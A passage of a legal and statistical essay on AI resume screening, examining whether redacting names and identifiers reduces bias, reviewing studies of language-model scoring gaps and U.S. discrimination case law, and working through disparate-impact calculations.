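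To find out why, Keita and colleagues varied the two sets of cues separately on 300 resumes with four of the models. The male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate for three models in the recruiter role but only one in the HR expert role. The male wording raised it in all eight cases. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, so perfect redaction would have left the rest. The phrases came from a language model's list of stereotypes, and real men and women differ less neatly in how they describe themselves. The models were also mostly old, and the study measured salary estimates, not shortlisting.

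Editing a resume sometimes changes its score in a way that looks like a reaction to race. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) altered names and activities in publicly available resumes and compared the scores with those of the originals. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Asian versions 0.36 lower, the Black versions 0.35 lower and the White versions 0.30 lower, so nearly all of the penalty was unrelated to which group the edit suggested. GPT-4o, however, scored the Asian versions 0.29 higher than the originals.

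### Real applicants

Researchers can hold qualifications equal by inventing resumes, but disparate-impact law starts from whoever applied, so evidence from real applicants is especially useful. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software first removed names, locations, phone numbers and other personal details from each resume, then rearranged it into standard sections. Nine language models scored each masked resume against the paired job, using a prompt that told them in capital letters not to judge on race, gender, nationality or other protected attributes.

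The researchers counted a score at or above each model's median as a pass, and used the race and gender that applicants had reported themselves to calculate impact ratios. The lowest ratios for some of the models were:

| Model | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
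| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Match Score (Eightfold) | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |

Even with redacted resumes and an instruction to be fair, eight of the nine language models fell below the four-fifths threshold on race, and all nine did on race and gender combined. Disparities that large can attract a regulator's attention. The four-fifths ratio compares each group's pass rate with that of the most successful group, which was often Asian applicants. With GPT-4o, 76.6% of Asian applicants passed, compared with 68.5% of White, 65.9% of Black and 59.3% of Native American applicants. The gap between Black and White applicants alone was small. GPT-4o passed about two-thirds of applicants, and a stricter cut-off could give quite different ratios.

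All four authors work for Eightfold, the company that sells Match Score, and Match Score did better than the language models on almost every measure. They credit its fairness partly to its never considering race or sex. But the language models received the same masked resumes, so masking cannot explain the difference. It more likely comes from how Eightfold trained Match Score, which the paper describes in little detail. The study also has no comparison with unmasked resumes, so masking may have narrowed the gaps, widened them or had no effect. Applicants from different groups may also have differed in experience or in the jobs they chose. Anzenberg and colleagues do show that a masked screen can fail the four-fifths rule on a real applicant pool.

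Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found the same pattern in a tool that never used resumes. They obtained 4 million applications to 1,746 positions, screened between 2018 and 2022 by pymetrics, whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The games contained no explicit identity cues such as names, colleges or hobbies, which goes further than any resume redaction, and the company also tried to remove bias from each model. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the threshold. But 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Only 40% of applicants had reported their race, so the figures could shift if the rest were different.

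### When removing names hurts

Redaction helps a group only if the screener would otherwise have penalised names associated with it. That was a fair assumption for early language models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name, and asked for a yes or no to a phone interview. Each model received 24,024 pairs, based on 6,007 real job postings. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White names, a larger gap than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers.

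Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names over White names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, was neutral on both race and gender. Gao and colleagues did not test redaction, but their results imply that hiding names from GPT-3.5 would have helped Black applicants, while hiding them from Llama 3.1 8B would have removed an advantage of about three points. Someone who redacts resumes without first testing the model does not know which group the change will help.

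Neither these models nor those in the redaction tests are the latest. The newest models in the Singapore study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. There seems to be no published test of redacted resumes on their successors.

The same unexpected result has appeared with human recruiters. For *Going Blind to See More Clearly*, Hiscox and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,100 Australian public servants from 14 agencies to shortlist candidates for a fictional job, using either named or de-identified applications. When names were visible, participants were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men. Ethnic minority candidates also did better when named, and Indigenous women gained the most, with a 22% higher chance of being shortlisted. De-identification would have removed a preference for the people it was supposed to protect. Because this was an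 exercise, some participants may have been more careful about diversity than they would be when filling a post on their own team.

*Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a French programme in which the public employment service randomly sent employers with real vacancies either anonymous or ordinary resumes. Minority candidates were less likely to get an interview, or the job, when their resumes were anonymous. The paper offers two explanations. Firms could decline to take part, and those that agreed seem to have been treating minority applicants comparatively well already. Also, a recruiter who can tell from a name that an applicant comes from a disadvantaged background may be more forgiving of a gap in employment than one reading an anonymous resume. Because the firms volunteered, the result is weak evidence about employers who discriminate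 and would refuse to join, and redaction might do the most good at those firms.

The Swedish evidence is more encouraging. Åslund and Skans (2012), in *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?*, compared parts of Gothenburg's city administration that adopted anonymous applications with parts that did not. Both women and people of non-Western origin became more likely to reach an interview under the anonymous procedure. The offices were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them could have contributed. Women also received more job offers, but applicants of non-Western origin did not, perhaps because anonymity ends at the interview.

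## Intentional discrimination and the use of proxies

Redaction has mixed effects on who gets selected, but it gives an employer good evidence about whether anyone rejected an applicant for being Black or a woman.

To win a disparate-treatment claim, a plaintiff must prove that a protected characteristic motivated the decision. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described a common method in *Pacific Shores Properties, LLC v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), drawn from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The plaintiff points to a similar person whom the employer treated better, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the plaintiff tries to show that the reason is a pretext. Redaction makes the first step difficult, because similar people should get similar scores whatever their race or sex.

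Evidence of anonymisation covers only the details the software removed, and only until someone opens the full file. It doesn't show why the employer chose its criteria. A manager who wants to hire fewer women could redact every name and then tell the model to mark down applicants with career gaps.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar situation in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), which held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The employers had argued that a company could refuse to hire gay or transgender people without learning any applicant's sex. Justice Gorsuch answered with a hypothetical application form that has one box to tick for anyone who is Black or Catholic. An employer who rejects everyone who ticks the box breaks the law, even if it avoids learning any individual applicant's race or religion. An employer who deliberately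 adopts a rule based on a protected characteristic therefore can't defend it by saying they didn't know whether a particular applicant had that characteristic.

An employer that screens anonymised resumes can still face a disparate-treatment claim if someone chose a criterion because it correlates with race or sex. But many criteria chosen for legitimate reasons also correlate with race or sex.

### Knowing about a correlation

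The Hazen Paper Company fired Walter Biggins when he was 62, after he had worked there for more than nine and a half years. His pension would have vested at ten years. According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), a 35-year-old replaced him and a jury awarded him $565,000. An appeals court upheld the verdict because it thought the firing showed age bias, but the Supreme Court disagreed, 9–0.

In *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court restated its reasoning from *Hazen Paper*. Years of service usually rise with age, but the two are "analytically distinct", so an employer can take account of one while ignoring the other. Firing someone to save on a pension also doesn't depend on a stereotype about older workers. But *Hazen Paper* left an exception for employers that target people close to their pensions on the assumption that they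 are likely to be older. Pension status is then a "proxy for age", and the dismissal is age discrimination.

*Kentucky Retirement* went further, by five votes to four. Kentucky gave extra years of pension credit to police officers and other workers in hazardous jobs who became disabled before they qualified for a normal pension. They could qualify at 55 with five years' service. Charles Lickteig worked past 55, became disabled, retired at 61 and got no extra credit. The rule depended partly on age, but the majority held that a worker in his position had to show that age, not pension status, "actually motivated" the difference in treatment.

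Length of experience on a redacted resume raises the same question. Suppose an employer tells the model to prefer people with under ten years' experience because the job pays a junior salary. Under *Hazen Paper*, that is a decision about experience, not age. If the employer gives the same instruction because it wants younger staff, it is using experience as a proxy for age. The prompt, resumes and scores would be identical in both cases, so a court would have to look for the employer's motive in e-mails and testimony.

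An employer may also know that its criterion hurts one group. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran, a practice the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). In 1971, Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, got the second-highest score for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners, but the state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and gave the job to a veteran with a lower score. Two years later she had the third-highest score for another post, and the state ranked her behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores. Fewer than 2% of the state's veterans were women, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case.

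A lower court decided that the consequences for women were too inevitable to have been unintended. The Supreme Court reversed, 7–2. It accepted that legislators could foresee the effect, but held that a discriminatory purpose requires more than foresight. The decision-maker must have "selected or reaffirmed" the policy at least partly "because of", not merely "in spite of", the harm to a group. Feeney sued under the Constitution because Title VII has an exception for veterans' preferences. Courts also use constitutional methods of proving purpose in statutory cases, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Pacific Shores*.

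### When a neutral criterion stands in for a group

In 2007 the city of Newport Beach, California, had 73 group homes for people recovering from alcohol and drug addiction, whom federal housing law protects as disabled. Many residents wanted the homes gone. Outside lawyers warned the city that regulating the homes but not vacation rentals would risk discriminating, and the council set up a committee to replace the lawyers. The ordinance the council passed in 2008 did not single out group homes and also restricted some other shared housing, but in practice it barred new group homes from most residential areas. One council member described the aim as "No new ones anywhere" unless an applicant could prove a need under federal law.

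The trial judge rejected the disparate-treatment claims in *Pacific Shores* because the city had treated the homes no worse than certain other group housing. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that an authority can be liable even if it harms others along with its target, and that evidence of discriminatory purpose was enough to get the case to trial. That evidence can include statistics, the history of the decision, the sequence of events, departures from normal procedure and records of deliberation.

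The same list would apply to redaction in a hiring case. An employer looks innocent if it has redacted resumes for years and kept its criteria stable, but not if it started redacting just after a complaint and, in the same week, added a criterion that falls hardest on the people who complained.

The Ninth Circuit defined proxy discrimination in a footnote. It arises when a policy uses seemingly neutral criteria so closely associated with a group that using them amounts to openly discriminating against the group. The court's example was gray hair, which has a close enough "fit" with age. The court added that when a criterion does not almost exclusively indicate membership of the group, a plaintiff needs evidence that the decision-maker was targeting the group.

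A degree from a women's college is that closely tied to sex, but a hobby twice as common among women as among men is not, because in an evenly split pool a third of the people who list it are men. Cues that are loosely tied to a trait individually can still be closely tied to it in combination, as they were in the Singapore test. The Ninth Circuit had written criteria in mind, so it is unclear whether a court would treat an unwritten combination of cues as a single criterion. The plaintiff would also have to show that the combination affected the score.

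The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, took a narrower view of proxies in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Catastrophe Management Solutions* (2016). Chastity Jones, who is Black, interviewed in 2010 for a telephone job in Mobile, Alabama, and the company told her she had been successful. The human resources manager then asked about her short dreadlocks and said the company could not hire her with them. "They tend to get messy," the manager said, adding that she wasn't saying Jones's were. The company's written policy banned "excessive hairstyles" and did not mention race. Jones refused to cut her hair and lost the job.

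The EEOC argued that banning dreadlocks is race discrimination because the style is physiologically and culturally associated with people of African descent. It expressly gave up any disparate-impact claim. The judges upheld the dismissal, holding that Title VII protects immutable traits, that the EEOC had not alleged dreadlocks were one, and that unequal harm to a group is not enough by itself to support a claim of intentional discrimination.

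When the Eleventh Circuit (2017) declined to rehear the case, Judge Martin and two colleagues dissented. She argued that the only remaining reason for rejecting Jones was a stereotype of Black hair as unprofessional, since the manager had admitted that Jones's own hair was not messy. Judge Jordan replied that the policy applied to every race, and that the argument that Black people wear dreadlocks more often was better suited to a disparate-impact claim. Some scholars agree with the dissent. A law review article, *Protecting Protected Characteristics* (2024), presents Jones's experience as a notable example of discrimination by proxy.

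Much of what redaction leaves on a resume is, like a hairstyle, something the applicant chose. Under the Eleventh Circuit's rule, marking down resumes that mention Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical dance, would not by itself be intentional race discrimination. Under the Ninth Circuit's footnote, it might be, if the dance is closely enough associated with race. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the plaintiffs in Newport Beach had strong evidence of discriminatory purpose and the Alabama case ended before anyone gathered evidence. A plaintiff challenging an AI screen of redacted resumes would be unwise to drop the disparate-impact claim, as the EEOC did.

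### A model that infers sex

In all of these cases a person wrote or applied the rule. Suppose instead that an employer redacts every identifier, writes a neutral prompt and sincerely wants a blind screen, but netball and a volunteering post raise the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant is a woman, and the score falls as that estimate rises.

The argument that this is treatment because of sex starts from causation. In *Bostock*, the U.S. Supreme Court told courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Sex need not be the only or main cause, and an employer cannot defend itself by showing that it treats men and women equally as groups.

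The result of the but-for test depends largely on what the court changes. If it changes the applicant's sex but not the resume, the score stays the same, because a man who lists netball loses the same points. The Court in *Bostock* said that Title VII does not prohibit an employer from firing a woman for supporting the wrong sports team if it would do the same to a man. It also distinguished between traits that cannot be separated from sex and traits that are related to it "in some vague sense". Netball seems to be related to sex only in that vague sense.

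But a court could instead change the model's estimate from female to male and leave netball on the resume. The score then rises, so sex, as the model estimates it, is a but-for cause of the rejection. It should be possible to get this kind of evidence. Interpretability researchers did something similar when they suppressed the direction for race inside language models and saw the bias fall.

The causation argument is much stronger for some features than for others. For example, Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down resumes containing the word "women's". A man who had captained a chess club would not have used that word, so he would not have been marked down for it. Changing the applicant's sex would therefore remove the penalty, which is close to the reasoning in *Bostock*.

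The opposing argument is that nobody intended to discriminate. Title VII's disparate-treatment rule, as *Bostock* and *Hazen Paper* describe it, covers employers who intentionally rely on the protected characteristic. A program has no motives, and the only people involved were trying to keep sex out of the decision. Unlike the employer in Gorsuch's example, which wrote its rule on purpose, this employer got a tool that did not follow its rule against using sex.

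Intentional discrimination does not require ill will. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), which Gorsuch relied on, an employer made women pay more into the pension fund because women on average live longer. It lost even though it had no hostility to women and its statistics were accurate. So accuracy would not be a defence for a model that marks women down because of some average. But the managers in *Manhart* chose sex as the criterion, and no one does so when resumes are anonymised. If an employer honestly believes its screen is blind, the argument that it lacked intent fits the decided cases better, and disparate impact is the more natural claim.

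### Carrying on after an audit

An employer's honest belief is harder to maintain once an auditor reports that anonymised resumes still reveal group membership. How much the employer's legal position changes depends on what the auditor found.

If the auditor shows only that a classifier can guess sex from the redacted resumes, that adds little to a claim of intentional discrimination, since the screening model may not use that information. If the auditor finds that women pass less often, *Feeney* helps the employer. Massachusetts knew that its hiring preference for veterans disadvantaged women and kept it, yet the Supreme Court found no discriminatory purpose. Likewise, an employer who keeps a screen because it is cheap and seems to pick good people is acting "in spite of" its effect on women. But the Court's definition of discriminatory purpose covers actions "selected or reaffirmed" because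 of such an effect, so a decision to keep the screen can itself be discriminatory. An e-mail showing that managers liked having fewer women on the shortlist would be evidence of that purpose.

The most dangerous audit finding for the employer is one that shows how the model scores applicants, for example that it lowers scores when the wording suggests a woman. An employer that keeps using the screen after such a finding is deliberately using one it knows depends on sex. *Feeney* helps the employer less here, because the Massachusetts rule did depend on veteran status and disadvantaged male non-veterans too. The passage in *Bostock* about an employer who avoids learning an applicant's sex applies much more closely than it did before the audit. A plaintiff would have a serious argument for intentional discrimination, though it stretches both precedents beyond their facts.

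A finding that does not establish intent is still useful as evidence. The Ninth Circuit has said that a plaintiff needs "very little" evidence of a discriminatory motive to get past summary judgment, where a judge can end a case without a trial. The Eleventh Circuit is stricter on proxies, but it also accepts that statistics can sometimes help prove intent. The Justice Department now argues that unequal effects matter only as evidence of intent.

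This gives employers a reason not to audit their screens, because a company that never does so has a stronger defence to a disparate-treatment claim. But not knowing a screen's effects is no defence to a disparate-impact claim. Changing the screen after seeing results by race carries its own legal risk under *Ricci v. DeStefano*.

### Definitions that leave out intent

Some scholars would not look for a motive at all. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) argues that there is no clear legal test for variables that stand in for race or sex, and proposes one. He imagines a bank whose model uses two variables, whether the borrower changed surname and how many joint accounts the borrower holds, each of which explains half of the variation in loan defaults. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the predictive power of both variables drops to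 zero, because they had predicted default only as signs of divorce.

The rugby bonus that a model learned from biased recruiters disappears in the same way once the data include a column for sex.

Fagan would require a decision-maker to drop a proxy if the model is just as accurate without it. Between two equally accurate tools, only the one with the weaker total "proxy power" would be lawful, regardless of intent. Where dropping proxies reduces accuracy slightly, lawmakers could cap proxy power and refine the cap as they learn more. He proposes strict liability for using a near-perfect substitute for a protected characteristic, so the employer's state of mind would not matter. Plaintiffs would still have to find the better tool, which they can do only if they can get data to test.

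In hiring, it is hard to decide what a tool should predict accurately. A bank knows which of its borrowers defaulted, but an employer using a prompted language model often has no performance records to test the model against, and can never know how the applicants it rejected would have done. The employer also cannot use Fagan's check on the tool's own scores, because a score from a redacted resume depends only on the text. Once the statistician has accounted for the whole text, adding the applicant's sex explains nothing more, however unfair the score is.

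Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz define proxy discrimination differently in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), treating it as a subset of disparate impact. It occurs when a decision-maker relies on a neutral criterion that is useful at least partly because it correlates with the protected group, even if nobody intends this. The Ninth Circuit instead classes proxy discrimination as a form of open discrimination and looks at how closely the criterion fits the group. Michael Tschantz compared the competing definitions in *What Is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) and found that some depend on statistical association, some on causal effects and some on intentions.

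These disagreements lead to different answers for ordinary resume features. In the rugby example, 80% of applicants who listed the sport were men, which is probably too loose a fit for the Ninth Circuit to treat rugby as a proxy. Prince and Schwarcz would call it a proxy because it was useful only through its link with being male. Fagan would drop it because a model that predicts job performance is just as accurate without it. Length of experience is linked to age but may predict performance in its own right. Prince and Schwarcz would object only if some of its usefulness came from the link with age, and Fagan would let the employer keep it unless an equally accurate tool relied less on proxies.

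Fagan's definition and Prince and Schwarcz's fit language models better than the case law does, because no one chose the weight that a model gives to rugby on a resume, but both would be hard for judges to apply. If courts stopped accepting liability without intent, neither definition would help a rejected applicant unless a legislature adopted it.

### The Montgomery County case

By contrast, in a case now before the Supreme Court, the plaintiffs allege intent, and the dispute is whether they must also show a particular kind of harm. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Montgomery County, Maryland, changed its admissions rules for four selective middle schools to take account of poverty levels at applicants' schools, after which the share of Asian American students fell. A parents' group, the Association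 for Education Fairness, sued in 2020, claiming that the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans.

The county then replaced the in-person exam with a lottery. Pupils qualify through standardised test scores, but those at more affluent schools, where Asian American pupils are concentrated, need higher scores. The county calls this a "colorblind lottery".

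The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, upheld the dismissal of the suit because Asian American students were not underrepresented compared with their share of applicants. On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether plaintiffs challenging a race-neutral policy must show harm measured against the applicant pool. The Associated Press expected arguments in the following months, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027.

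Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the Fourth Circuit's rule wrongly protects a policy even if officials adopted it specifically to admit fewer people of one race. Somin's wife was a lawyer for the plaintiffs in the earlier Virginia case on which the rule rests. Conversely, when the Ninth Circuit (2014) refused to rehear *Pacific Shores*, a dissenting judge objected that the court had allowed liability for "sinister intent" without evidence of discriminatory effect.

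Suppose women make up 40% of applicants and 55% of those who pass a redacted screen. A manager who wants fewer women to pass adds a neutral-looking criterion, and their share of those who pass falls to 45%. Because that is still above their 40% share of applicants, a claim would fail under the Fourth Circuit's rule even if the manager's e-mails proved that intent.

The Maryland case is about a public authority and the Constitution, so the ruling will not directly bind private employers under Title VII. The women in this example already have a good argument under *Bostock*, where the U.S. Supreme Court held that Title VII protects individuals and that treating groups equally does not excuse intentional discrimination against one person. An acceptable impact ratio is therefore no defence to proof that someone rigged the criteria.

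A win for the parents could still affect redaction indirectly. Some employers hide names or colleges because they hope to hire more minority applicants. A rejected white or Asian applicant could argue that this neutral policy has a racial purpose, and might not have to show that their group had fallen below its share of the applicant pool. The applicant would still have to prove that the employer meant to disadvantage the group, which is hard when the policy only hides information, and does so for everyone.

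## Showing that a redacted screen has an adverse impact

An applicant who can't prove that an employer intended to discriminate may still be able to prove that its screen had an adverse impact, starting with a count of who passed in each group.

### What redaction does to the numbers

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. A language model reads their full resumes and passes 252. The employer then redacts the same resumes and runs the model again. It passes the same number of applicants, but a slightly different set of people.

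| Screen | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted | 180 (30%) | 72 (18%) | 0.60 | 4.3 |
| Redacted | 168 (28%) | 84 (21%) | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The last column tests whether luck could explain the gap. It divides the difference in selection rates by the standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that luck alone would produce in a pool this large:

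z = (rate of A − rate of B) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/600 + 1/400)]

Here p is the overall pass rate, 0.252. The standard error is 0.028, so z for the redacted screen is 0.07 ÷ 0.028, or 2.5. A gap at least that wide, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in 80. Statisticians usually call a result significant when z exceeds 1.96. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds for suspicion.

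Redaction helped 12 more people from group B pass. But if passing were unrelated to group, about 101 of the 252 people who passed would have come from group B, and only 84 did. The redacted screen still fails both the four-fifths rule and the significance test.

The screen fails narrowly. If four more people from group B and four fewer from group A had passed, the ratio would be just over 0.80 and z would be 1.9. Some judges consider how easily a few different results would change the outcome. In *Waisome v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey* (1991), 78% of Black candidates and 90% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to police sergeant, a gap with a z of 2.68. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, still found the evidence too weak, partly because the gap would not have been statistically significant if two more Black candidates had passed.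 The employer in the example could try the same argument, though its ratio is 0.75, compared with 0.87 in *Waisome*.

### Counterfactual tests and group outcomes

A properly redacted screen will pass a counterfactual test that changes only the names. A more careful auditor changes the languages and hobbies, as the Singapore researchers did. Suppose the example's screen passes that test too, because no cultural cue affects its scores, but it marks down career gaps, which 10% of group A and 45% of group B have.

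| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No career gap | 162 of 540 pass (30%) | 66 of 220 pass (30%) |
| Career gap | 6 of 60 pass (10%) | 18 of 180 pass (10%) |
| Everyone | 168 of 600 pass (28%) | 84 of 400 pass (21%) |

The totals are the same as before, and the impact ratio is 0.75, even though two applicants with the same work history have the same chance of passing regardless of group. An auditor who tested only cultural cues would report that the tool is fair, but a plaintiff could still sue using the pass rates.

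Conversely, a model can infer group membership almost every time and still pass 25% of each group. Its impact ratio is then 1, so there is no disparity to sue over. It might even deduct points for a hobby associated with group B and still reach equal rates, if group B's applicants had stronger work histories. That deduction might support a claim of intentional discrimination, but the ordinary disparate-impact statistics would not reveal it.

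Counterfactual tests are most useful to a plaintiff after the counting, when the argument turns to what caused the gap.

### Where the four-fifths rule misleads

The impact ratio doesn't depend on how many people applied. If only 100 people had applied in the example and the rates had stayed the same, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would drop to 0.8, a value that chance often produces. If three of ten applicants from one group pass and two of ten from the other, the ratio is 0.67, and one more pass in the second group brings it to 1. An employer that fills each job from a small pool can therefore fail the rule repeatedly by chance, or have a real problem that doesn't show up in any single job's results. Combining the results of many jobs that use the same screen helps in both cases.

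Very large pools have the opposite problem. With 60,000 applicants from group A and 40,000 from group B, pass rates of 28% and 27.3% give a ratio of 0.975 and a z of 2.4. The gap is statistically significant, and group B gets about 280 fewer interviews than it would at group A's pass rate, but the ratio passes the four-fifths rule. The First Circuit, which covers much of New England, considered a similar gap in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black police officers and cadets failed a hair test for cocaine, compared with about 0.3% of white ones. Nearly everyone passed, so the impact ratio was about 0.99. The court held that statistical significance was enough and that the officers did not also have to show the gap was large in practice. This is hard to reconcile with *Waisome*, so a small but statistically significant gap may be enough to show adverse impact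 in Boston but not in New York.

The Boston case also shows that the four-fifths rule is weak when a screen passes most people. If 90% of group A and 74% of group B pass, the ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the rule. Yet the screen rejects group B more than two and a half times as often as group A, and z would be 6.7 in the 1,000-person pool.

The EEOC's 2023 technical assistance on AI hiring tools gave employers a plain explanation of how to calculate adverse impact for software. Its example was a personality test scored by an algorithm, which 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%) passed, a ratio of 0.5. The agency warned that passing the four-fifths rule might not be enough to show that a tool was lawful, and suggested that employers ask vendors which standard they had used. It removed the document from its website in January 2025. The guidance had never bound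 the courts, and its removal did not change Title VII or the case law.

### Which practice caused the gap

A plaintiff also has to connect the gap to something the employer did. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Clara Watson, a Black bank teller in Texas, sought four promotions and lost each to a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and let its supervisors, all of them white, use their judgment. The Supreme Court held that disparate-impact law covers subjective judgments as well as tests and diplomas, since otherwise an employer could avoid liability under *Griggs* by adding an interview to a biased test.

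Nobody can list the criteria a language model uses when told to rank resumes by "best fit", just as nobody could list the supervisors' criteria in *Watson*. The case therefore makes it hard for an employer to argue that the lack of a fixed rule protects a screen from challenge.

Writing for four justices, Justice O'Connor added that the plaintiff must identify the specific practice responsible. A majority adopted that requirement a year later in *Wards Cove*, a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where most of the unskilled cannery workers were Filipino or Alaska Native and most of the better-paid staff were white. The Court said the workers should have compared the racial makeup of the people in the better jobs with that of the qualified people available to do them. They also had to show that each practice they challenged had a significant effect of its own.

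The first of those points can protect an employer whose job has a real minimum requirement. Suppose the job in the example is nursing, and that 30 applicants from group A and 80 from group B have no licence. Among the licensed, 168 of 570 and 84 of 320 pass, or 29.5% and 26.3%. The ratio is now 0.89 and z is 1.0. The plaintiff could still challenge the requirement that excluded those 110 applicants, but a nursing licence is easy to defend, whereas a requirement of "five years' continuous experience" would be much harder to defend.

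The second point is harder to apply when a screen combines a redaction filter, a prompt, a model and a cut-off. An employer that keeps its records can test each part by rerunning the same resumes with redaction switched off, with one line of the prompt deleted, or with a lower cut-off, and seeing which change closes the gap. In the example, switching redaction off widens the gap, so the filter is not the cause. If deleting an instruction to prefer unbroken employment made the rates equal, that instruction would be the practice to challenge.

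Often no single change will close the gap, because the model weighs hundreds of small features together. The plaintiff can then invoke the 1991 exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated for analysis, but has to prove that they cannot. The sponsors' memorandum on the 1991 Act helps somewhat, because it would treat practices that work together as parts of one test as a single practice, such as the height and weight minimums for Alabama prison guards in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Even without the exception, a plaintiff has a good argument that a model's score is one practice, because the workers in *Griggs* never had to say which questions on the Wonderlic test had kept them out.

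The exception does not apply to age claims. Congress added it to Title VII but not to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005) the Supreme Court held that *Wards Cove* still governs age cases. An older applicant challenging an AI screen must therefore identify a particular practice, and has to rely on the argument that the score is itself that practice.

An employer also cannot excuse a screen that has an adverse impact by pointing to fair results later on. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), four Black employees of a state welfare agency, who were provisional supervisors, failed a written exam they had to pass to keep the jobs. About 54% of Black candidates passed, compared with 80% of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. Connecticut then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 14% of all the white ones, and argued that this "bottom line" favoured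 Black candidates. The Supreme Court rejected the defence, 5–4, reasoning that Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete and that other people's promotions did not help the four who had failed.

Suppose recruiters interview everyone who passes the redacted screen in the example and hire 15 people from group A and 10 from group B, which is 2.5% of each group's applicants. Under *Teal*, the applicants from group B whom the screen rejected can still sue over its selection-rate ratio of 0.75. The Uniform Guidelines say that federal agencies will usually not bring a case when the overall result is balanced, but this policy does not stop applicants from suing.

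It is less clear whether *Teal* applies to individual criteria within the model. If the prompt tells the model to reject anyone with a two-year career gap, that rule is a barrier like the Connecticut exam, and a plaintiff could challenge it even if the screen passed each group at the same rate overall. If the gap only lowers a score that other strengths can raise, no one fails because of the gap alone, and the employer can argue that the final score is the only barrier.

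These are the standards the courts have applied, and the Justice Department's 2026 opinion would require stricter proof of causation.

### Counting groups after the labels are gone

An auditor needs to know each applicant's group, which redaction is meant to hide, so employers usually store that information separately. The Uniform Guidelines expect employers to keep records of selection by sex, race and ethnicity, and many application forms ask for these in a voluntary section that recruiters do not see. An employer can give each applicant a number, send the redacted resume to the model under that number, and let only the auditor match scores to the answers. If an employer keeps none of these records and employs noticeably few people from a group, the Guidelines allow enforcement agencies to infer adverse impact from the missing data.

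Voluntary answers are often incomplete, as they were in the pymetrics study. The Guidelines do not cover age, so an employer may have no record of applicants' ages, especially after removing birth dates and graduation years.

When applicants haven't reported their race, auditors can estimate it. One common method starts with how often people with a given surname belong to each racial group, then adjusts for the racial makeup of the applicant's neighbourhood. This requires the applicant's name and address, which redaction typically removes, so the auditor has to work from the original file.

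Random errors in estimating group membership also shrink the measured gap. In the example, suppose the method puts 15% of each group in the wrong one, at random. The people labelled as group A now include 510 who belong to it and 60 from group B, and the labels for group B are mixed in the same way. The measured pass rates become 27.3% and 22.5%, the ratio rises to 0.82 and z falls to 1.7, so the unchanged screen now appears to pass both tests. Real errors are not random, and they can also exaggerate a gap. If the method tends to miss Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and those applicants tend to do well in the screen, the measured gap will be too wide.

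A plaintiff who can name the screening criterion can sometimes show adverse impact without applicant data. In *Dothard*, the Supreme Court accepted national figures showing that Alabama's height and weight minimums would exclude about 41% of women and under 1% of men. The Court used census figures in a similar way in *Griggs*. Someone challenging a written rule against career gaps could likewise use national employment surveys. Surveys can't replace applicant data when nobody can state the model's criteria, because no survey measures how many women write resumes that the model would score highly.

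### Mobley v. Workday

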